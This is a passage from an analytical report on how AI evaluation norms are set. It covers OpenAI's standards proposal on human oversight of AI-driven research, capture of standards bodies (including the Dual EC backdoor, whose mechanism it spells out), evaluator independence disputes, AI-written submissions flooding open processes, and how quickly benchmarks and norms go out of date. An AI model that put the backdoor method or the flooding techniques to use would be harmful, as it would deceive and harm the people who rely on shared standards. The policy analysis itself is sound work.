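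| ISO/IEC 42119, part 8 | Not known | Not known | In progress, May 2026 |
| JTC 21 standards | May 2023 | Due April 2025 | Risk management text unfinished, May 2026 |

The table counts the time taken on the network's guide from the San Diego meeting, although members had already worked together for a year. The projects that moved fastest produced voluntary advice on narrow subjects. JTC 21 has been the slowest to finish, and its standards affect companies most directly. This fits Simcoe's finding that commercial stakes delay agreement at the IETF, but JTC 21 also has a harder technical task, since its standards must suit products as different as medical software and recruitment tools.

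### What OpenAI's proposal would change

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI asks the US to lead an international effort on standards for the most advanced models. The main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors.

Under the OpenAI proposal described in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process and build on existing AI safety institutes, with advice from developers, academics and independent experts. The countries on OpenAI's list largely match the network's membership, but they include Germany and India, which are not members in their own right. The standards would not require licences or approval before release, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

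The proposal names three subjects. The first is how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI does by itself inside a company. The second is human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is a common way of classifying and reporting incidents by severity.

These subjects would extend evaluation norms beyond testing finished models. An outsider can run a benchmark on a released model, but only a company's own records show how much of its research is done by AI. Such a standard would therefore depend on companies granting access to those records. In the same month, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators inside AI companies to have full editorial control over what they report.

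The proposal would also need the norms that governments have so far left out, because it would identify the most advanced models by their capability benchmark scores. An evaluator's choice of token limit could therefore decide whether a model falls under the standard.

Incident reporting may be the easiest part to agree on, because countries have a practical reason to want it. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address* that US and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Both sides would need to know which incidents count. OpenAI wants common definitions to cover failures during testing as well as in real use. Engineers can write the reporting form, but governments would have to decide how serious an incident must be before they tell a rival.

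In a separate plan, OpenAI promised to work with other leading laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", including standards for when development should slow or stop. It was already talking to Anthropic and Google about a body modelled on the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who wanted the body to test the most powerful systems before release and to be funded mostly by industry. The head of the Canadian company Cohere had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". A few companies could probably agree faster than ten governments, but other countries and competitors would have less reason to accept the result.

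Even an agreed standard needs people who can check whether a company follows it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. The foundation will have no ISO text on benchmarks or red-teaming for language models until the committee finishes part 8.

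## Can the most active participants capture the result?

Some participants in technical standards work do capture the process, meaning they steer it towards their own interests. US courts examined two cases in detail, and in both the companies worked from inside respected organisations with written procedures. Capture is easier to suspect than to prove, though, because the people best placed to steer a process are often the ones who know most about its subject.

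### How taking part turns into control

Joining an open process is free, but following a group's mail, calls and drafts for four hours a week over 18 months takes about 310 hours, which costs $31,000 at $100 an hour. In an invented example, a group is choosing a token limit for tests of AI agents. A limit of 2 million tokens would be worth $1 million to a developer with a cheap, fast agent, because rivals' agents would run out of tokens. The same limit would cost each of 500 small evaluators $10,000 in misleading results. Together they would lose $5 million, but none of them would spend $31,000 to save $10,000, so only the developer would send somebody. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

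The developer's engineer then offers to write the draft, a job few others want. If the draft sets the token limit at 2 million, anyone who prefers 10 million has to argue for a change, and people who have never thought about the limit will leave it unchanged.

Groups also tend to pick their chairs from people who turn up reliably. A chair decides what the group discusses and when to stop, and under rough consensus also decides which objections still need an answer. A chair with a stake in the result therefore has a lot of power, even without being dishonest. A chair who sincerely thinks that token limits are settled will put them last on the agenda, and the meeting may end before anyone gets to them.

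The engineer can also outlast the opposition. If 20 volunteers object to the limit and each has a 10% chance of giving up every month, about three will be left after 18 months, since 0.9^18 is about 15%. The company, meanwhile, replaces an engineer who leaves. Under Resnick's guidance, IETF chairs should keep answering an objection even when the objector has tired of it, but that works only if somebody remembers the objection.

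### When the active participants are also the experts

The best reply to the worry about capture is that the most active participants are active because they know the subject. A developer who has watched agents fail in thousands of runs probably understands token limits better than a regulator does. Developers also have to apply whatever the group decides, and a norm they cannot follow will go unused. The Model Context Protocol began as the work of one company with a stake in the outcome, and its competitors adopted it because it was useful to them.

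This reply is right for many technical questions, so the number of company employees in a group is weak evidence of capture. Comparing people with similar experience but different employers is more informative. If engineers whose companies sell expensive agents want a limit of 50 million tokens, while equally experienced engineers with cheap agents want 2 million, their employers' interests are probably influencing them. Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because engineers who work with cheap agents do see most tasks finish early.

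It is better to look for evidence that outsiders can check, such as repeatable test runs. Experts with good reasons can usually explain them, so a refusal is a warning sign, especially if the group goes ahead anyway. A change of position is also revealing. If a company argues for a low limit until it releases an expensive agent, then argues for a high one when nobody has run new tests, the change probably reflects its interests rather than new knowledge.

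### What four disputes proved

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' (ASME) boiler code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the US market for these devices, and a small competitor, Hydrolevel, had just won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president, John James, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped plan a letter from McDonnell & Miller asking ASME about time delays. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply without consulting the full subcommittee. The reply cast doubt on devices like Hydrolevel's, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that the rival product violated the code.

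By the time Hydrolevel complained, James had become chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion but helped write a critical sentence in its answer. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that ASME was liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court described organisations like ASME as "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity".

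*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes an electrical code that many US governments adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing around electrical wires, in more buildings. The proposal then needed a majority at the annual meeting, where any member could vote. Makers of steel conduit, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. Group leaders told them where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals.

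The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members supported it by 390 to 164. The association's board let the result stand because the steel companies had not broken its rules. A jury agreed that they had followed the rules, and found that Allied Tube acted partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found that the company had subverted the process. It put the plastic manufacturer's lost profits at $3.8 million, which US antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court ruled that the companies could not defend themselves by describing the campaign as political lobbying.

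The evidence on Microsoft's Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind .docx files, is more mixed. A draft of more than 6,000 pages went to ISO and the IEC under a fast-track procedure. In the weeks before the September 2007 ballot, nearly a dozen countries became participating members, and most of them voted yes. The draft still failed. It needed two thirds of the participating countries that voted for or against, and it got 17 of 32, or 53%.

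In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted to support Microsoft's Office Open XML format. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and said this broke its policy. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. After a review of the draft, 24 of 32 participating countries approved it in 2008. ISO rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

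The Swedish offer and the invalid vote are well established, but no court or regulator found that recruitment had decided the international result. Microsoft's competitors had lobbied hard on the other side, and the text had changed between the ballots.

The fourth case involves a government agency, the NSA, and a random-number generator, Dual EC, which NIST standardised in 2006. Encryption software needs secret numbers that nobody can predict. Dual EC produces them from two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the NSA supplied. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator calculates *s*Q from a secret value *s* and outputs most of one coordinate. It then calculates *s*P and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret value.

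Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. The output omits 16 bits of the coordinate, so this person can recover *s*Q by trying all 65,536 possibilities. They can then multiply *s*Q by *d* to get *s*P, and from that calculate the next secret value and every number after it.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out publicly in 2007. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported from leaked documents that the NSA had eventually become the standard's "sole editor", and NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. Emails that NIST later released show that one of its staff asked in 2004 where Q came from and learned that the NSA opposed generating it in an openly random way. Academic researchers proved that the design allows a back door by replacing the points with their own, for which they knew *d*, and breaking encrypted connections made by real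 software. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept *d*, though the refusal to generate Q openly is strong circumstantial evidence that it did.

The NSA was also probably the best-informed participant. The claim that the most active participants are the experts would therefore have been true in this case, but relying on it would have misled the committee. Advisers who reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to build up its own cryptographic expertise so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently.

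### How concentrated is participation?

*The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) used public email and co-authorship records to map who works with whom at the IETF. The most active 10% of participants sent almost half of the emails, though influence had become somewhat more decentralised over time. Email counts are a rough measure, because someone who patiently answers newcomers' questions also sends a lot of mail. An author's place in this network was also related to whether working groups adopted their drafts, but well-connected authors may simply write better drafts.

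An earlier study from largely the same team, *Characterising the IETF through the lens of RFC deployment* (2021), found that North Americans fell from about three quarters of RFC authors in 2001 to less than half in 2020. Authorship became more international, but the time from first draft to publication more than doubled over the same period. The longer process favours people whose employers pay for their time.

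Open projects without much money at stake show a similar concentration of power. Shaw and Hill's *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014) used 683 wikis to test Robert Michels's "iron law" that democratic organisations come under the control of a few leaders as they grow. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about how the wiki was run, and they more often undid edits by experienced contributors who were not administrators.

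This is good evidence that power can concentrate without corporate interests, but it does not prove that growth causes the concentration or that the results were worse. An administrator who undoes many edits may be protecting quality. Contributors can also abandon a wiki more easily than a standard that regulators use, so wiki administrators have more reason to keep them happy.

Computing power and access to models are a further source of control in AI evaluation, because tests need both. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the documented roles of all ten members of the international network of AI institutes in its three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating data in the earlier work to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation,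 but no document records it running a model.

Adan and colleagues distinguish participants who contribute tasks, data or languages to a test from those who set its framework, including what counts as harm, which metrics to use and how to score the answers. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors of the report on the 2025 exercise but did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources to run it were at most partly independent. The analysis relies on published documents, which may leave out some of the work. It isn't evidence that anyone meant to exclude Kenya, since dividing the labour by who has the computers would produce the same pattern.

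### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets transparency and copyright duties for companies that build general-purpose models, and safety duties for those that build the most advanced ones. A code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. The Commission started work on the code on 30 September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants in four working groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text, publishing drafts in November, December and March. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline but still quickly for a text on such contested subjects.

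Two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access. Developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants joined large online meetings and submitted questions that others could vote up. The organisations also objected that the consultancies helping the Commission run the process had commercial ties to the technology industry.

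The Commission had announced the workshops in advance and justified them by saying that the code was mainly addressed to the developers. The AI Act supports that reasoning, since it lets the Commission's AI Office invite all providers of these models to help draw up codes and gives civil society, other companies and academics a supporting role. The experts who drafted the code were not company employees, unlike the editors in many standards groups.

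Special access is therefore well documented, but it is unclear how much it changed the text. Critics can point to the third draft, which moved some risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, from the list companies had to assess to a list they could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. But the final code still expects companies to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

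The published drafts show what changed but seldom who asked for it. An outsider could look for capture by comparing each change between drafts with the written comments of developers, civil society and academics. If only developers had requested a change, and the chairs gave no technical reason for making it, that would be evidence of capture. It would be evidence against capture if independent researchers had also requested the change.

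### Who writes the rules for independent evaluators?

Evaluators, like companies that sell AI models, have a stake in the result. They benefit from norms that require evaluation, and they have started to write the norms for their own trade. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

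Under AEF-1, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to a model, and ideally access to its internal workings. It also needs enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and must control the scope and methods of its work and how it presents its findings. The company under test must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators publish a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose relevant conflicts and explain their methods.

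The forum's open letter of September 2026 applies similar ideas to evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 200 people have signed it. The signatories want evaluators to have editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. They ask companies to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Companies would give evaluators the same access as privileged staff and could not retaliate by suing them or cutting off funds. Companies could remove sensitive material from a publication only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as privacy or security.

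Practice falls short of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and its agreement let it disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Readers know that evidence is missing but cannot weigh it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the company's own conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in Anthropic. Anthropic also chose as an evaluator the consultancy Accenture, with which it already had a joint business selling Claude to companies. Whether the signatories would accept this depends on how significant they consider that business.

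Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry to oversee it. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, had worked as a policy adviser at OpenAI and then at a charity in the effective altruism movement, a major funder of AI safety work. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' shareholders funded the groups that evaluate oil companies, but allows for exceptions among the members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

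People involved in the forum answered by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which lists gaps in the standard:

- The checklist asks whether staff work for the company under test at the same time, but not whether they have just left it or are discussing a job there. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR had disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report.
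- AEF-1 bars control by the company under test but not expressly by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.
- The standard cannot remove an evaluator's fear that a critical report will cost it future access.

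The first gap is the easiest to fix. Scientific journals commonly require authors to disclose interests from recent years, and *PNAS* requires disclosure for the previous 48 months. The third is the most serious because a company that invites its evaluators does not need to threaten them.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated three weeks before the first critique, addresses part of it. Employees of Anthropic gave 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI gave 6%, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. People cannot evaluate a developer's systems if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. The policy sets no minimum period for people who recently left a developer, which is also one of the gaps in AEF-1. The forum does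 not appear to have published a detailed reply to Bak-Coleman's second post by 5 December.

These ties are good evidence of a conflict of interest but weak evidence that any particular finding was wrong. The conflict still deserves attention because of what has been found in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and medical device studies reported favourable results about 27% more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Donations from a company's employees are a more distant link than sponsorship, so that figure doesn't apply directly here. Researchers could check whether AI evaluators with closer ties report fewer problems in the same models, but few models have had enough outside evaluations for this comparison.

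The forum's conditions may soon matter more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law passed in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. Many of these laws and bills rely on existing standards because legislators found few rules of their own to apply, so the people who wrote those standards may define independence for regulators.

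Kalkar and colleagues worry that if the leading companies set the terms of evaluation, it will serve those companies and neglect everyday uses such as screening job applicants. They also work for organisations that evaluate AI, and Chowdhury signed the forum's letter. The field is so small that its critics, its standard-writers and the people its standards govern overlap.

### Which defences would have helped

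The historical cases failed at different points, so no single rule would have prevented them all.

| Case | Weak point | Defence that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrolevel | Two officials could shape an official answer to a company's own question | Recusal from drafting as well as discussion, and review by people without a stake |
| Allied Tube | New members could vote immediately | A membership cut-off date, or a balance rule for the final vote |
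| OOXML in Sweden | Companies joined just before the vote | A cut-off date and disclosure of incentives |
| Dual EC | One agency supplied numbers that nobody else could check | An open method for generating the numbers, and independent experts |

Balance rules limit how many seats one interest can hold. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, uses categories such as producer, user and general interest. Its usual benchmark is that no category should hold more than a third of the seats on committees for safety standards, or a majority on committees for other standards.

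This would make a vote like the one on plastic conduit much harder to win by recruiting voters. It would do less to prevent capture during drafting, because 10 producers with paid staff can easily do more work than 20 volunteers. The categories are also hard to apply to AI. A cloud company may build models, sell computing to other developers and use AI in its own products. An evaluator that receives over a third of its revenue from developers' employees might count as general interest, although a critic would object.

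Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers discount a participant's opinion, but people with a stake in the result can still take part. Recusal excludes them only if it covers every stage. James stayed out of the discussion about Hydrolevel but still worked on the answer. For a dispute over token limits, a sensible compromise would let developers present evidence and answer questions but not draft the rule or judge whether the group had answered an objection. Similarly, when the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they let panellists with relevant ties to industry join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

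Paid places address the cost of taking part more directly. The EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work, but this funding does not give them a vote, as the European AI committee shows. In the token-limit example, $31,000 would pay one person to represent 500 small evaluators who together stand to lose $5 million. But a paid representative who cannot run tests has to rely on the developers' results. Kenya's role in the joint exercises suggests that funding should cover computing and model access as well as salaries.

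Rotating chairs prevents one person from controlling an agenda for years, but it also loses experience. The IETF's leaders are selected by a committee whose ten voting members are drawn at random from eligible volunteers, with no more than two from one employer. If a fifth of the volunteers worked for one company, a random draw without that limit would give the company three or more seats about a third of the time. For evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation because familiarity can make repeat evaluators less critical. New evaluators would need time to learn a company's systems, so replacing part of a team at a time seems better than replacing all of it.

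Even when evaluators rotate, the company still chooses and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the body assigned evaluators, an evaluator could criticize a company without risking its next contract there. The body would then be the obvious target for capture, so it would need its own rules on balance and recusal.

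Antitrust law helps enforce some of these rules. After Hydrolevel, standards organisations had a financial reason to supervise their volunteers, and after Allied Tube, companies could not assume that following a meeting's rules would protect them from liability. In 2004 Congress exempted standards organisations that register from triple damages, but it did not extend this protection to participants. The remedy is slow, and the Supreme Court ruled on Hydrolevel's case 11 years after the letter. It also requires a harmed business that can sue. A competitor shut out by a biased test might have an antitrust case, but a patient harmed by an AI system that passed a weak test usually would not.

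### Does AI make it cheaper to flood an open process?

Capturing a result by outnumbering the other participants no longer requires recruiting people. The steel companies had to pay for 230 people to travel to a meeting, whereas a language model can write 230 different objections for a few dollars.

Fake opinions were being submitted in large numbers before language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted more than 7 million using automated software, and a campaign funded by broadband companies submitted millions more in people's names without their consent. Much of the text came from templates, which officials can detect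 by searching for repeated phrases.

Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the site received. Weiss asked people to tell the generated comments from human ones, and they did no better than guessing. He then told the agency, which removed his comments. In a later field experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 letters to US state legislators, and the legislators answered those written by AI almost as often as those written by people.

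Low-quality submissions have already taken up open-source maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, estimated in 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports the project received were worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. Curl stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The senders mostly wanted rewards rather than influence over the project, but volunteers still had to spend time on each report.

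There seems to be no documented case in which AI-written submissions decided a technical standard. The evidence shows that flooding a standards process with submissions has become easy, but not how much this harms groups that weigh arguments instead of counting them. An IETF chair can ignore 1,000 messages that only support a proposal, but language models can also write plausible technical objections, which the chair has to read. If each objection takes 20 minutes to check, 1,000 of them would take more than 330 hours, and the delay would benefit a company that wants no standard.

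A chair can use an AI model to group similar objections. This would reduce the work but might hide the one unusual message that identifies a real flaw. Requiring people to prove their identity stops invented participants, but it also deters employees who need to object anonymously, and it doesn't stop a real engineer from submitting AI-written arguments. For evaluation norms, a better filter is to ask for a test run that others can repeat, because they can expose a forged result by running the test themselves. The group would have to help small evaluators who cannot afford a run, or the filter would shut out the people it is supposed to protect.

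## How can an agreed norm keep up with changing AI capabilities?

Every defence against capture takes time, and AI models improve in the meantime. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can become too easy. When its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to the technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for a model released in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the software company Vellum, which cites OpenAI's results. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98% and calls the tier saturated.

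Repairs to the test may explain part of the rise. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, no model could have scored above about 62% on the old version. Astra's 97.6% on the new version means that it solved 40 of the 41 private problems. A group that began writing a norm around Tier 4 in July 2025 and finished 14 months later would have required a test that no longer separated the best models.

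### How far does a norm drift?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI agents can do. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the agent works.

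If the horizon doubles every *d* months, and a group takes *T* months to agree on a norm that then stays in force for *L* months, the horizon will be 2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*) times as long when the norm expires as when the group began. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an industry reference page, gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time as about 129 days, or 4.2 months, for models released since 2023. The table applies this formula to several procedures, using invented lifetimes and an invented drafting time for the formal standard.

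| Norm | Months to agree | Months in force | Growth by publication | Growth by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default in a testing tool, replaced every quarter | 0 | 3 | none | 1.6 times |
| Guide like the International Network's | 7 | 12 | 3.1 times | 22 times |
| Delphi study like that of Saeri and colleagues | 9 | 12 | 4.4 times | 31 times |
| Formal standard | 24 | 36 | 51 times | 18,000 times |

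No one knows whether the trend will hold for five years, so the last figure is not a prediction. It means that the drafters of a five-year standard cannot tell what sort of system it will have to cover. Even the guide's figure is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 104 to 158 days, gives from 13 to 47 times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also fits a trend only to models released since 2024. That trend doubles every 89 days and would give about 90 times.

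A group can also start by deciding how much change in capabilities it will tolerate. If it accepts a fourfold change, it has two doublings, or about eight and a half months. That period has to cover both drafting and use, so if the group took seven months to write a guide, it would have to retire the guide after six weeks of use.

This arithmetic applies only to the parts of a norm that depend on what models can do. A definition of "attempt" does not go out of date, a rule that evaluators must report the token limit does so slowly, and the limit itself does so quickly. In software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a person would need, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. If that relationship holds, a limit of 10 million tokens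 that was ample when the drafters began the guide would have to be about 90 to 220 million by the time they finished. The real shortfall would probably be smaller, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve tasks with fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks.

The doubling time depends on evaluation norms. When METR enlarged and repaired its task set in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. AISI found that the trend on its cybersecurity tasks was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A group therefore has to settle some of the questions its norm is meant to answer, such as which tasks and token limits to use, before it can measure how quickly the norm is becoming outdated.

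### Can experts see the change coming?

Drafters could allow for changes in AI capabilities if experts could predict them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as one did, in July 2025. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

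By then 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including some about energy and weapons. Individual forecasters did no better on these than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. AI capabilities change faster, which is a reason to prefer the trend formula to the no-change one when choosing how often to revise a norm.

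A risk estimate can go out of date even faster. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A regulator who used the headline figure of 0.3% would have relied on an assumption about AI that was already wrong, although the same study contained the 1.5% estimate that matched AI's actual ability.

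Experts have also overestimated AI's practical effects. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to language models finished all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, and that virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. Forecasters thus underestimated how well models would score on tests and overestimated how much that ability would help novices in the lab. Newer models may help novices more than those of mid-2025, but a norm that uses a benchmark as a proxy for danger has to allow for both errors.

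The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

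In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the longest software task that any model would complete four times out of five by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median forecasts were between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030. If task length doubled every 129 days, models would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months, reaching eight hours in autumn 2026. By October, METR had published no figures for newer models that could confirm this.

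Forecasts based on past trends can also be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. A model released in February already measured about 12 hours. Since a group can't predict from expert opinion or trends when a norm will fail, it needs ways to notice the failure and respond.

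### Living standards and living guidelines

The HTML standard that web browsers follow has no editions. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) wanted to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter language. Apple, Mozilla and Opera disagreed and set up their own group, WHATWG, to keep developing HTML. The two groups later worked together but disagreed about whether to publish numbered editions. WHATWG dropped version numbers in 2011 and has revised its text continuously since. The W3C published numbered editions, starting with HTML5 in 2014, so that companies and governments would have something fixed to cite.

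The W3C's editors copied many changes from WHATWG's living text and made others of their own, so a programmer could find different rules for the same feature in two documents, both called the HTML standard. Browser makers mostly followed WHATWG. In May 2019 the two organisations agreed that WHATWG would maintain the only text and the W3C would review snapshots of it.

WHATWG's continuously revised text won because the people who had to apply it were also writing it. Four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) govern WHATWG, and a change normally needs a test and the support of at least two browser makers. AI evaluation has no similarly small group that can settle a question by adopting an answer, and few people would want four developers to control its norms. But WHATWG's practice of keeping a permanent copy of the text after every change would work well for AI evaluation.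 It would let evaluators cite the exact wording of a norm, such as a token limit, that applied on a given day.

In medicine, researchers have measured how quickly advice goes out of date. In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 US clinical guidelines and estimated that half of such guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues checked 100 systematic reviews, which summarise all the studies on a question, for signs that they were out of date, such as a new study that changed the estimated size of an effect by at least half. These signs appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews, and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

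Shojania's signals matter more for AI than the timescales, because two people can use them to judge whether guidance is out of date and reach the same answer. Editors of living guidelines use similar rules to decide when to reopen one recommendation without reopening the rest. In November 2020 the World Health Organization advised against the drug remdesivir for patients in hospital with Covid-19. New trial results led it in April 2022 to suggest the drug for people with milder illness who were likely to end up in hospital, without having to reconsider its advice on every other drug.

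Groups that produce such guidelines usually keep a question permanently open only if the answer affects real decisions, the evidence is weak and new studies are likely to change it. A token limit meets all three conditions, but the definition of "attempt" does not. Frequent updating is also expensive. Australia's Covid-19 guideline group published weekly updates early in the pandemic and stopped when its government funding ended in 2023.

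### Expiry dates and registries

A norm with an expiry date lapses unless somebody acts to keep it, so inaction no longer favors the existing norm. The IETF applies this rule to drafts, which expire after six months. At METR's estimated doubling time, the length of tasks that AI agents can do grows by a factor of about 2.7 in six months.

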